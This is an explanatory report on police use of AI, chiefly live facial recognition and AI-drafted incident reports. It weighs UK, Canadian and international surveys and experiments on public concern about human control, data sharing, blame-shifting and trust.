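# Police use of AI: public worries about missing human control and lost confidentiality

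## How do police use AI, and who sees the information?

Police use many kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) software for work that officers and clerks would otherwise do by hand, such as comparing faces, searching records, estimating risks and writing up incidents. AI has no agreed definition. Muir and O’Connell (2025), in *Policing and artificial intelligence*, a study for the British think tank the Police Foundation, note that most definitions refer to machines that perform tasks requiring intelligence. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

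In public discussion, people often worry that a machine will decide what happens to someone with no responsible person in charge, and that personal information will reach people who should not have it, through sharing, theft or misuse. How justified each worry is depends on what the software does, who acts on its output and who can see the data. British forces publish their policies and results for live facial recognition, which makes it easier to follow from start to finish than most police AI.

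### Four groups of use

The most debated use is identifying people, mainly by their faces. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three ways police in England and Wales do this. Retrospective facial recognition compares a face in a stored image, such as a still from a video doorbell, with a police database after an event. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of images of people police are looking for. Operator-initiated facial recognition lets an officer photograph someone with a phone and check the picture on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that objects to the scans as intrusive, reports that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, was trialling the phone version with 100 officers in November 2026.

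Other tools combine and search records. News From The States reported in *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) that police in Cape May County, New Jersey, turned to AI for clues in the decades-old disappearance of an 11-year-old boy. Muir and O'Connell imagine a similar search during an emergency call, in which software transcribes the caller's words, looks up the stalker she names and finds that he holds a firearms licence. Police systems already hold these facts, but the software shows them to one person within seconds. This helps the caller, and it is also why record searches raise questions of confidentiality.

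Risk prediction uses past data to estimate what is likely to happen, such as where demand for officers will rise. In Muir and O'Connell's survey, the uses that forces had adopted or were considering included demand forecasting, risk management of warrants and early identification of exploitation. Only nine forces replied, so the answers give some idea of the range of these tools but very little idea of how common they are.

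The remaining group of tools generates or summarises text. Officers in New Jersey towns including Mount Holly and Eastampton now rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States. Other text software redacts documents, removing personal details before they go to prosecutors. This helps protect confidentiality, provided the software misses nothing. Muir and O'Connell cite a 2023 review which estimated that manual redaction took about 770,000 hours and that digital tools could free at least 618,000 of them. Bedfordshire Police use a redaction tool called DocDefender.

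### How far adoption has gone

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, stated in 2023 that all forces used data analytics and at least a third used advanced forms of it. It said most AI applications served internal organisation, including sorting emergency calls. Muir and O'Connell, who report these figures, add that there is little public information about which tools forces have and how they use them.

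Facial recognition is better documented. Every force in England and Wales can run retrospective searches through the Police National Database, and together they run more than 25,000 a month. According to the Home Office factsheet, thirteen forces had used live facial recognition by November 2025. *England* (2026), an article from the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, adds Cambridgeshire, Norfolk and Thames Valley to those thirteen. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* (2025) found that cameras scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice the 2023 figure, and that recorded van deployments rose from 63 to at least 256. The government plans to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50 and spend £115 million over three years on a national centre for police AI.

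The number of arrests from live facial recognition varies widely. In Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot that led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police then announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. British Transport Police, the force for the railways, scanned a similar number of faces in London at a cost of £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). One plausible reason for the difference is that the railway force's watchlist concentrated on people with a record of offending on the network.

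### Live facial recognition from watchlist to deletion

British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for that trial, assigns each step to a named role. An officer of at least superintendent rank must first authorise the deployment in writing, though an inspector may do so in an emergency. The authorising officer must judge whether the deployment is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and should refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim.

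Staff then build the watchlist using photographs from the force's own custody records or, if it has none of the person, from the Police National Database, according to British Transport Police's *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The list can include suspects in serious offences, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders, such as sexual harm prevention orders. The head of intelligence or a deputy approves it. Staff may create it no more than 24 hours before the deployment, so that it does not include people the police are no longer looking for. Only staff with the relevant role can use the systems that produce the list, and they move the images to the facial recognition computer on an encrypted USB drive.

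At the site, a camera films everyone who walks through the "zone of recognition", the area where it can capture a usable image of a face. No officer chooses whom to scan. Signs must announce the camera, and commanders must remind officers that they cannot compel anyone to walk past it and that reasonable alternative routes exist. A plain-language government guide, also titled *Police use of facial recognition*, explains that the software blurs the faces of people who are not on the watchlist. The force may keep the camera's ordinary video footage for up to 31 days.

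The software detects each face in the picture and converts its features into a string of numbers, called a biometric template. Nobody needs to look at a template, and anyone who did would learn little from it, but it still counts as biometric personal data. Each company's algorithm has its own format, so changing algorithms means making new templates from the original photographs. Role-based permissions limit which staff can use the system. However, its engineers may seek remote support from NEC, which developed the algorithm, or from a partner company, Bedroq, which could give people outside the force access to the equipment.

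Next the software compares the template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces, explains that the score produces an alert only if it passes a threshold set beforehand. People choose that threshold. A higher one reduces false alerts, in which the software matches two different people, but lets more people on the watchlist pass unnoticed.

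The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition algorithm that the London and South Wales forces use. At the forces' settings, it had an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone when the watchlist held 10,000 images. At that worst rate, three million passers-by would produce 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police counted ten among more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The force said the sample was too small to be statistically significant.

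When a score passes the threshold, the system displays the new image beside the watchlist photograph, with information on why the person is of interest. The operator who monitors the system can see this, and so can engagement officers, who approach people and can receive alerts on mobile devices over a password-protected connection. The engagement officer makes the final decision, with the operator's advice if needed. Under the policy, an alert alone never justifies an arrest, search or detention. The officer should make further checks first, unless the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting is impossible. The Silver Commander, a more senior officer, can halt the whole deployment.

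Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on 29 December 2025, cameras in Manchester city centre scanned 34,400 faces in a little over four hours and compared them with a watchlist of 8,684. The system issued 11 alerts, and officers made three arrests. Ten days earlier it had issued 14 alerts, all correct, of which six led to arrest and seven to no action. Officers there evidently do not arrest everyone who is correctly matched, but these figures don't show how carefully they checked each match.

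If there is no alert, the software automatically erases the passer-by's template immediately. British Transport Police delete the watchlist, and the biometric data behind any alert, within 24 hours of the deployment, while national guidance allows up to 31 days for false alerts. Police can keep material longer if they need it for an investigation or a complaint. British Transport Police also keep an audit log of who used the system, when, on what information and for what stated reason. The public sees only totals, such as the number of faces, alerts and false alerts.

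### A report drafted from body-camera audio

Police can use AI to draft a report from a recording of an encounter. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model (software trained to produce text) turns the transcript into a police-style narrative. The officer reads and corrects the draft, adds what the microphone could not pick up, and takes responsibility for the final report.

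The officer therefore decides what the final report contains, but starts from a selection that the software has already made. An omission is harder to notice than a wrong sentence. More people also see the information than see a face template. Supervisors, prosecutors and defence lawyers may all read the finished report. If a supplier runs the software on its own servers, the words of victims, witnesses and bystanders pass through that company's systems as well. A police report also has to be kept, because a court may need it years later.

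### Decisions, confidentiality and privacy

Both procedures are forms of decision support, in which AI informs a decision that a person then makes. An autonomous decision takes effect without a person making or approving it. The Home Office factsheet says that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", and the written procedures support this for stops and arrests. The description fits less well when no alert appears, because the software alone rules out almost everyone who walks past. This does passers-by no harm, but if the software misses a wanted person, no officer has the chance to overrule it.

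The label also doesn't show how much control a person has. Human oversight means that a responsible person can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does. An officer who accepted every alert without checking it would still be making the decision, but with hardly any oversight.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people see and use information, and only for permitted purposes. Privacy is a person's wider interest in limiting what others collect and infer about them, and how they use it. If police delete a commuter's facial template within a second, she has lost no confidentiality, but they have still scanned her face. British Transport Police accept that this affects her privacy, and instruct authorising officers to treat the human right to private life as relevant whenever someone passes a camera.

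Data security is narrower than confidentiality. It covers the encryption, passwords and access controls that keep intruders out and information intact. Even with good security, an officer with a valid password can breach confidentiality by looking up a former partner out of curiosity.

### Policing by consent

British policing has a tradition of "policing by consent", usually traced to the founding of the Metropolitan Police in 1829, which holds that police authority rests on public approval. The consent is that of the public as a whole, so a suspect cannot escape arrest by withholding it. Public approval also matters in practice because police depend on people to report crimes and give evidence. Muir and O'Connell note that the inspectorate for England and Wales therefore treats legitimacy, measured by public trust and confidence, as part of the value of policing, alongside effectiveness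 and efficiency.

Facial recognition makes it somewhat harder to separate collective from individual consent. Big Brother Watch objects that officers with handheld devices scan people who have not agreed to it. A defender of the technology can answer that police have never needed each person's permission to look for suspects in a crowd, and that the public's approval is what counts. That answer makes public opinion part of the case for the technology. The Home Office accepts this in its survey report *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which gives policing by consent as the reason for asking people what they think.

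Approval also means less when people do not know what they are approving. In that January 2025 survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, a quarter had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, and about a third had never heard of the handheld version.

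## Are lack of human control and loss of confidentiality the public's main worries?

Surveys only partly support the idea that lack of human control and loss of confidentiality are the public's main worries. The two ranked highest in the one British survey that offered people both, but fear of false accusation was almost level with them. In the largest British survey, people worried most that police would blame AI for their own failures. Surveys that listed other concerns produced other rankings. Far more people in Britain support police use of AI than oppose it, so many of those who worry must object to how police might use it rather than to its use at all.

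### A survey that offered both worries

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* is the clearest test, because its list of possible concerns included both lack of human control and loss of confidentiality. The institute, a British research body, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In October and November 2024, they questioned 3,513 people across the UK from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone, some because they don't use the internet. In a question about facial recognition in policing, people could choose as many concerns as they liked.

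| Concern about police facial recognition | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Police relying too heavily on it instead of their own judgement | 57% |
| Sharing of the personal information it gathers with third parties | 56% |
| False accusations of innocent people when it makes a mistake | 54% |
| Difficulty of knowing who is responsible for a mistake | 45% |
| Job losses | 42% |
| Weaker security of personal information | 37% |
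| More discrimination than by police officers | 15% |
| Less accuracy than police officers | 13% |
| Delays in identifying people | 7% |

The top two worries are only one point apart, which is too close to rank them. Worry about false accusation is close behind, and it overlaps with the worry about human control because a careful officer could stop a machine's mistake from leading to an accusation.

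The top concern is that officers will still make the decisions but stop using their judgement, rather than that a machine will decide alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. On confidentiality, more people chose data sharing as a concern than chose weak security. Better encryption would do little to address the larger group's concern, because a police force can pass data to a company securely.

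Worry about sharing seems to have grown. Only 38% chose it in the institute's previous survey, in 2022/23. That survey had different respondents and left out Northern Ireland, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Ninety-one percent of respondents thought police facial recognition was beneficial, and 39% said it concerned them, so at least 30% held both views.

### How other lists change the order

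Confidentiality seems to be the leading worry by a wide margin in the Home Office survey of January 2025, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*. From a list of concerns, 68% of respondents chose the risk that someone could misuse or hack the technology, 49% chose false identification, and 46% chose lack of control over what data police collect. The 3,920 respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 40% of those invited took part.

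That 68% is hard to interpret because the option combined two different risks, hacking by outsiders and misuse. Misuse could mean an officer looking up a neighbour, but it could also mean police pointing the cameras at a peaceful protest, which breaches nobody's confidentiality. The Home Office gives figures for six concerns, none of which covers officers relying too much on the software or a machine acting without a responsible person. So the survey can't show whether people would have ranked human control above hacking.

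Wording also affected how many people worried about error. While 49% chose false identification, only 19% chose the concern that the technology is unreliable or inaccurate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's list shows a similar gap, with 54% for false accusation and 13% for lower accuracy than police officers. These answers don't necessarily conflict, because someone can think a system is usually right and still fear what happens to people when it is wrong. But researchers who asked only about accuracy would have concluded that few people worry about mistakes.

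Concern about bias varies even more between surveys. In the Home Office survey, 20% chose it, compared with 15% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's. The Institute's option was that the technology would discriminate more than police do, so a person who thinks officers and software are equally biased had no reason to choose it. For *Divergent Perspectives* (2026), Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair surveyed 2,014 adults in Canada online in May 2025 and asked them to rate their concern about each risk separately. About 72% were at least somewhat concerned that police AI might unfairly target minority communities.

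Asking people to rate each risk separately tends to produce higher figures than giving them a list, because they need only agree that something concerns them. The Canadian answers are more useful for comparing risks. About 77% were at least somewhat concerned about secondary use, meaning the use of information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. About three-quarters were concerned about surveillance that violates human rights and privacy. The shares who answered "concerned" or "very concerned" were 52% for secondary use, 51% for privacy and rights, and 47% for unfair targeting. Confidentiality ranks highest here too, by a small margin, but this survey also had no question about a machine deciding alone.

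Interviews don't restrict people to a fixed list of concerns. Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson interviewed 111 people in eight countries for *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI*. The paper lists bias, inequality and inaccurate decisions alongside invasion of privacy as citizens' concerns.

### Blame, and other people's risks

CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) is the largest of these surveys and gives the strongest reason to doubt the claim. CENTRIC, a research centre on terrorism and organised crime at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over across the UK between April and June 2025. It asked about risks to respondents, to society and to the police as an institution.

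People worried most that police would "pass the blame to AI if something goes wrong", and next most about errors and biases that harm particular groups. They worried less about their own privacy offline and about errors affecting themselves, although CENTRIC still describes online privacy as a sensitive issue.

Fear of blame-shifting is close to the worry about human control, but people who have this fear assume that an officer or a force is in charge and expect them to disown the result. They want accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. Having an officer oversee the system doesn't provide that if the officer can later blame the computer for a mistake.

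Privacy ranked low partly because of how the question was worded. CENTRIC asked about people's own privacy, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's option referred to personal information in general. Many people seem to think police AI mainly affects others. In the Home Office survey, 75% said facial recognition makes it easier to catch criminals, but only 23% said it makes them feel personally safer. A law-abiding person may expect no harm from a police database and still object to police sharing its contents.

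People were also more guarded about their own personal information. When CENTRIC asked whether they would provide it to train AI for policing and security, about 40% were unwilling, 29% were unsure, and only 9.3% were very willing. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 83% of respondents were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. That question covered the whole public sector, but police forces that buy software from companies face the same objection.

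### Trust falls when AI decides alone

In CENTRIC's survey, 61.3% supported police use of AI, 19.1% opposed it and 19.6% were neutral. 64.0% said AI improves police capabilities, while 12.4% said it undermines them. In more than 7,000 written comments, supporters expected AI to make policing more effective now and to improve the response to future crime. Opponents distrusted the police, thought AI was too immature, or feared that officers would start to see people as data.

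CENTRIC also found that 54.9% of respondents trusted police to use AI to support their decisions, but only 36.0% trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing. Distrust was 25.0% for decision support and 39.7% for autonomous decisions. This is good evidence that human control matters to people, but respondents did not generally reject autonomous decisions, since more than a third trusted them and about a quarter were neutral.

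The survey also described 32 specific uses, and the answers varied widely. Acceptance was highest for identifying possible perpetrators of child sexual exploitation (62.4%) and possible terrorists crossing the border (58.0%). It was lowest for AI that takes emergency 999 calls and decides whether to send officers (27.4%) and for automated decisions about suspects and prisoners (29.3%). Trust was lowest for the 999 system (26.3%) and for AI that decides whether to release prisoners early (26.6%).

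The use people trusted most was an autonomous decision, even though these results seem to show that people reject machines that decide alone. In that scenario, AI detects that a force is running short of uniforms, chooses replacements and orders them. The share who trusted it was 54.5%, slightly above the 53.2% for protecting a child from sexual exploitation. A bad uniform order does far less harm than a wrong decision on a 999 call, which can lead to a death. This suggests that the stakes matter at least as much as whether a person makes the decision. The scenarios differ in too many ways to separate the two, which would take an experiment that changes only who decides.

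Samuels-Wortley and colleagues found a similar pattern in Canada. About half of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI that automates routine tasks such as report writing. The figure rose to 67% for AI that predicts which individuals are likely to commit crimes, so that police can concentrate on them. People were more worried about this use even though officers would still decide what to do with the prediction, perhaps because the software picks out a person who may have done nothing wrong.

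UNICRI's *Not Just Another Tool* (2024) supports the same conclusion, though with weaker evidence. UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, surveyed 670 people on six continents between November 2022 and June 2023. Respondents generally supported using AI to investigate serious crimes, but concerns about privacy and discrimination made them wary of predictive policing and real-time decisions. Their worries about machine decisions were therefore linked to their worries about personal information.

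Survey questions can also describe a system that already includes human oversight. The Home Office told its respondents that, with live facial recognition, an officer reviews each match before approaching anyone. Given this description, 59% thought the technology always or usually acceptable for finding criminal suspects. This figure does not measure how acceptable they would find it without the review.

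### Demand for independent oversight

CENTRIC asked how closely an independent body should monitor each of the 32 uses. Demand for monitoring was highest, at 63.7%, for AI that reviews evidence and writes a summary of the case. In the scenario, solicitors read the summary and decide whether to charge the suspect, although CENTRIC presents this use as AI making its own decision in a high-risk situation. Respondents apparently wanted outside checks on software that only selects what a human decision-maker sees.

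Demand for independent oversight was next highest for a tool that detects whether child abuse images are AI-generated (62.1%), even though people largely accepted and trusted that use. Demand fell to 45.2% for sensors that direct police during demonstrations and to 36.7% for buying uniforms. CENTRIC concludes that people expect independent oversight wherever police use AI, but this slightly overstates the result for uniforms, where only a minority expressed a strong need for it.

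The survey also compared five measures that might build trust. Explaining the AI and justifying its use did worst, with 30.4% of respondents reporting considerable or very high trust and 39.0% reporting only slight trust or none. Compensation and redress did a little better (33.3% against 35.5%), as did forcing police to change a system after it causes harm (33.4% against 35.2%). Close monitoring (38.5%) and effective accountability (40.0%) were the only measures for which more people reported considerable or very high trust than slight trust or none. This order is consistent with the fear that police will blame the machine, but the differences between measures are small, and none won considerable or very high trust from a majority.

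When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what explanations people are owed for AI decisions in general, 62% of respondents thought that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% considered accuracy more important. This need not contradict the earlier finding about explanations, because people can think they have a right to an explanation without trusting the police any more once they get it. Laws and regulation were the most popular way of making people comfortable with AI, chosen by 72%, followed by procedures for appealing against its decisions (65%).

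In CENTRIC's survey, 75.5% of respondents wanted a mandatory accountability process before police deploy AI, and fewer than 20% thought current accountability was sufficient. The first figure probably overstates how settled people's views are, since few would object to accountability when asked about it with no mention of cost or delay. CENTRIC develops accountability tools for police and has argued for such measures since 2021, which may explain why so many of the questions were about accountability, though it doesn't invalidate the answers.

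### Acceptance without trust

People may accept a police tool because they see a need for it, but doubt that police will use it well. University of Queensland researchers and a data manager from the Queensland Police Service described this gap in *Accepted but not trusted* (Policing Insight, April 2026). They found that most of the community accepted data-driven and AI-assisted policing tools but far fewer trusted the technology. Melbourne Business School reports a similar gap for AI in general, with 49% of Australians accepting it in society and only 36% willing to trust it.

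The result matters for policing by consent, because a force that counts acceptance as approval will overestimate its support. Headline figures can add to the overestimate. The Home Office reports that 88% found live facial recognition acceptable for locating suspects, but that includes the 29% who said it was only "sometimes" acceptable.

People who trust the police are much more likely to support their use of facial recognition. In the Home Office survey, 81% of those with complete trust in the police supported it, compared with 30% of those with no trust. Even among those with no trust, only 39% were opposed, and the rest were neutral or undecided. The survey can't show that distrust of the police causes distrust of the technology, but if it does, better software would win over few of these people. UNICRI's respondents, however, trusted AI more than they trusted the police.

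### Who worries most

In Britain, ethnic minorities worry more about facial recognition. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that it concerned 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. Among Black respondents, 66% feared that police would rely on it too heavily and 59% feared that personal information would be shared, compared with 58% and 60% of Asian respondents. More than 60% of both groups feared false accusations. Lack of human control and loss of confidentiality are therefore prominent worries in these groups, but here too, fear of false accusations is about as common.

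Asian respondents tended to see more benefit than harm in most other uses of AI, so their concern about facial recognition doesn't come from a general dislike of the technology. People on lower incomes were less favourable to most uses of AI, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and other differences.

The Home Office found more opposition among men, people aged 16 to 34, Black respondents, lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, and people with degrees. People aged 55 and over and White respondents were more supportive. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say they would avoid, or consider avoiding, a place where police were using live facial recognition. Across the whole sample, 17% said they would consider avoiding such a place or spending less time there, and 4% said they would stay away completely. The technology could restrict where these people go even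 if it never produced a false alert.

In the Canadian survey, support for police AI varied widely between minority groups, so minorities shouldn't be treated as a single group. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues, who recruited extra Black and Indigenous respondents, found support among 62% of South Asian, 60% of Black, 46% of White and 29% of Indigenous respondents. They suggest that some Black Canadians may hope technology will make police treat people more consistently, and they link Indigenous distrust to the colonial history of Canadian policing. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them.

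Some respondents supported police AI and still had concerns about it. About half of Black respondents were concerned or very concerned about unfair targeting, as were 60% of Indigenous and 45% of White respondents. Racial groups differed less on privacy: their concern about violations of privacy and human rights did not differ significantly, and the difference for secondary use of data was barely significant. In Canada, at least, worry about personal information is more evenly spread across the population than support for police AI.

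These comparisons rest on small groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 198 Black people, and the Canadian survey had 193 Black, 164 Indigenous and 90 South Asian respondents. With 90 people, a percentage can easily be ten points too high or too low. The Canadian analysis also doesn't yet account for age, region or previous contact with police, any of which could explain part of the differences between groups.

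### What the samples and settings leave out

CENTRIC's sample was large but may not be representative. Qualtrics, a company that supplies survey respondents, recruited it online. Panels of this kind usually consist of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, and they may be more comfortable with technology than the average person. Only 27% of CENTRIC's respondents were 55 or older, while the Home Office weighted its results so that this age group made up 36%. Since older people were more supportive in the Home Office survey, CENTRIC may have understated support for police AI. It is harder to say whether its sample also changed the order of the worries.

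UNICRI's sample is the least reliable guide to public opinion. *UNICRI & INTERPOL*, a notice from the German crime prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, announced the study as a public survey, so many of the 670 respondents probably volunteered because the subject interested them. With so few people spread over six continents, the results can't represent any one country.

Information given before a question can also affect the answers. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues told respondents that AI means "smart computer programs" that may help police prevent and investigate crimes. Some definition was necessary because 43% had heard nothing about police AI, but this one mentions benefits and no risks. *Towards a responsible innovation* describes an older survey in which confidence in police use of predictive policing rose from 59% to 87% after people read a 150-word explanation.

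Naming a particular crime or place has a similar effect. In the Home Office survey, 8% said it was never acceptable to use live facial recognition to find suspects. When the survey then listed offences, 54% of that group accepted it for murder and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Across the whole sample, 79% found its use in high-crime areas always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. People asked a general question about police AI have to imagine the setting, and the worries they report depend on what they imagine.

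### Safety and privacy are not opposites

In *Safety, privacy, or both*, Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023), researchers at CENTRIC, tested a common assumption in debate that people must give up privacy to gain safety. They asked 43 people in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany to arrange nine strongly worded statements from "totally disagree" to "totally agree". Only one statement could go at each end, so people had to show what mattered most to them. The researchers then looked for people who had arranged the statements in similar ways and found five viewpoints.

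Ten participants put privacy first and thought it entirely appropriate to give false personal information online, even if this made police systems less accurate. Seven put safety first and accepted police monitoring of their behaviour online. Another ten welcomed AI as protection, for example to discourage aggression in crowds, but still wanted control over their personal information. Six held what the researchers call the "not me" view. They felt a duty to put other people's safety first and disapproved of falsifying information, but preferred to keep their own data out of police systems. Nine opposed surveillance, and only this group approved of destroying facial recognition cameras that led to biased over-policing. One participant fitted none of the five viewpoints.

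The groups overlapped more than these descriptions suggest. All five, including the people who put safety first, thought it reasonable to ask friends and family not to post pictures of them. Four of the five, including the opponents of surveillance, agreed that protecting others from terrorism and cybercrime mattered more than avoiding monitoring by police systems. Only the group that put privacy first disagreed.

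Someone with the "not me" view could truthfully say in one survey that they support police AI and in another that they would refuse to give it their data. This may explain why majorities support the technology while worrying about what happens to personal information.

The study can't show how common each viewpoint is. The German participants were all women, the Dutch ones had experience in cybersecurity and the British ones had a migration background. Some statements combined two claims, so a person might agree with one half and reject the other. One statistical test supported three viewpoints rather than five, but the researchers kept five because using fewer would have left out nine participants. None of the nine statements addressed whether a human or a machine should make the final decision, so the study helps explain the worry about personal information but not the one about human control.

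## Why do people want a human to make police decisions?

People may want a human to make police decisions because they expect a person to notice unusual circumstances, show mercy, listen to objections or take the blame. They can want these things without thinking that machines make more mistakes. Experiments support some of these reasons better than others, and they don't show a simple preference for officers over machines. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), Americans asked about predicting crime rated an officer deciding alone no fairer than a computer deciding alone, and they preferred a procedure that used both.

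### What a person can offer

A statistical model treats two people alike if their recorded data are alike. An officer can notice something outside the data, for example that a speeding driver is taking an injured child to hospital. So someone could believe that a machine is right more often than an officer and still fear that it will be wrong about them. Much of the evidence that people want a human for this reason comes from outside policing. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which patients worried that medical AI would neglect their particular symptoms and circumstances. It also cites a 2018 study in which people thought algorithms were as fair as managers at mechanical workplace tasks such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at tasks that seemed to need human judgement.

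Mercy is different from correcting a mistake, because a driver let off with a warning really was speeding. A more accurate machine could therefore leave less room for mercy. *Speeding into the Future*, a law journal article on traffic cameras, reports that Washington, D.C. issued more than 580,000 tickets using speed cameras in 2013, while its police officers issued roughly 80,000. Officers can't watch every road, so leniency explains at most part of the difference. It is hard to tell from the experiments how much people value mercy in policing. In the one by Hobson and colleagues, the officer always goes ahead with the search or patrol, so participants never see anyone let off.

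A person can also listen. Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, has found that people often accept an unfavourable decision if they think the authority made it in the right way. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, describes an experiment in which participants gave human judges an average fairness score of 4.4 out of 7 and AI judges slightly less than 4. When the AI judge offered a hearing and gave understandable decisions, participants rated it as highly as a human judge who did neither. So a machine can provide some of what people miss, but the experiment doesn't show that people would rate AI and human judges equally if both offered a hearing.

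The last reason is that people fear police would shift blame to AI, which was the leading worry in CENTRIC's survey. Hobson and colleagues argue that an officer can usually explain a decision when asked, whereas police leaders may struggle to explain what happened inside an algorithm. They also suggest that people give human decision-makers the benefit of the doubt because they can imagine good motives behind the decision. The evidence is mostly survey answers, so it doesn't show whether naming a responsible officer would make a machine's decision seem fairer.

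### Accuracy explains part of the preference

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about accuracy and fairness separately, so it is possible to see how far one explains the other. They recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks. Each participant read about one decision-making method applied to three tasks: predicting which areas of a city were at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and choosing where to settle refugees. Participants then rated the method's fairness from 1 to 7.

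| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| A person who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the computer's | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| A person who usually just follows the computer | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| A computer that nobody can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

In policing, only the procedure with close human involvement stood out. The other three scores were too close to separate statistically. The person alone also did poorly in policing compared with the other tasks. The researchers suggest this is because Americans had lost trust in officers after incidents such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, but they didn't test this.

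Across the three tasks together, participants expected a person alone and a computer alone to be about equally accurate, but they rated the computer less fair. This gap hardly changed when the researchers took expected accuracy into account. Expected accuracy did explain much of the preference for a person working closely with a computer over a person working alone. People therefore seem to want a person and a computer together partly because they expect fewer mistakes, but to dislike leaving everything to the computer for some other reason. The evidence for that dislike comes more from the tasks about schools and refugees than from the policing task, where there was no fairness gap between the person and the computer.

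Accuracy strongly affects support for AI when people are told how accurate it is. In October 2022, *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,008 Americans about AI in police surveillance, surgery, self-driving cars, armed drones and social media moderation. Participants read descriptions that randomly varied how often the AI was correct and who controlled it. Full machine control lowered support by 0.13 points on a five-point scale compared with full human control. Raising the share of correct results from 85% to 99% increased support by 0.39 points, three times as much.

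In some descriptions, control could switch between the human and the machine. People supported these systems about as much as fully human ones, so the possibility of human override was enough to prevent automation from lowering support. They didn't prefer shared control to human control, although the paper's discussion section says they did. These effects are averages across all five fields, and the effect in policing could be larger or smaller.

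The "trust paradox" is that people supported using AI more than they trusted it. The gap was widest for police surveillance, at about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Police surveillance also had more support than self-driving cars.

### An officer's judgement or an algorithm's

Hobson and colleagues studied only police decisions. In November 2020 they recruited 642 UK residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them one of eight versions of a story. In half the versions, a sergeant noticed men who looked suspicious and searched them. In the other half, an inspector sent extra officers to a crime hotspot, which left fewer for other places. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm. Participants then learned whether the decision had worked. The sergeant found either items for committing a crime or nothing, and crime at the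 hotspot either fell by 16% or stayed the same.

An officer acted in every version. The experiment therefore compares two ways for an officer to decide, and says less about autonomous decisions.

Participants trusted decisions more when the officer relied on experience rather than an algorithm, but this difference came entirely from the hotspot story. There, the average trust score was 0.19 for experience and −0.41 for the algorithm, on a scale where zero is roughly the average for the whole experiment. In the search story, the scores were almost identical (0.12 and 0.10). The paper's abstract reports that people found algorithmic decisions less fair, but the results show no overall difference in perceived fairness. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than experience for choosing a hotspot and slightly fairer for choosing whom to search.

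If people were concerned about individual circumstances, we would expect the opposite, since a search affects one person while a patrol affects a whole area. The researchers suggest that publicity about racial disparities in stop and search has made the British public alert to officers' prejudice, and that people may see decisions about whole neighbourhoods as more serious. Participants may also have expected a sergeant on the spot to rely on what he saw, whatever the algorithm recommended.

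People trusted the decision more when it turned out well. Average trust was 0.23 after a success and −0.23 after a failure, a larger difference than the overall one between decisions based on experience and those based on an algorithm. Success also made the decision seem fairer, though the effect was smaller. Outcomes mattered about equally for both kinds of decision, although the researchers had expected them to matter more for the algorithm. People judged the decision partly by luck, since the officer knew no more in the successful versions than in the others.

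Participants who had read about a successful algorithm were also more supportive of police algorithms in general than those who had read about an unsuccessful one. Among those who had read about an officer's own judgement, the outcome made no difference to their views on algorithms. This contrast falls just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that one story can shift opinions on a subject most people know little about.

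The participants were not typical of the UK, as two-thirds were women and more than half were under 35. The timing may also have affected the findings, because that summer an algorithm had lowered almost 40% of A-level exam results in England, and the government had withdrawn the grades after public anger.

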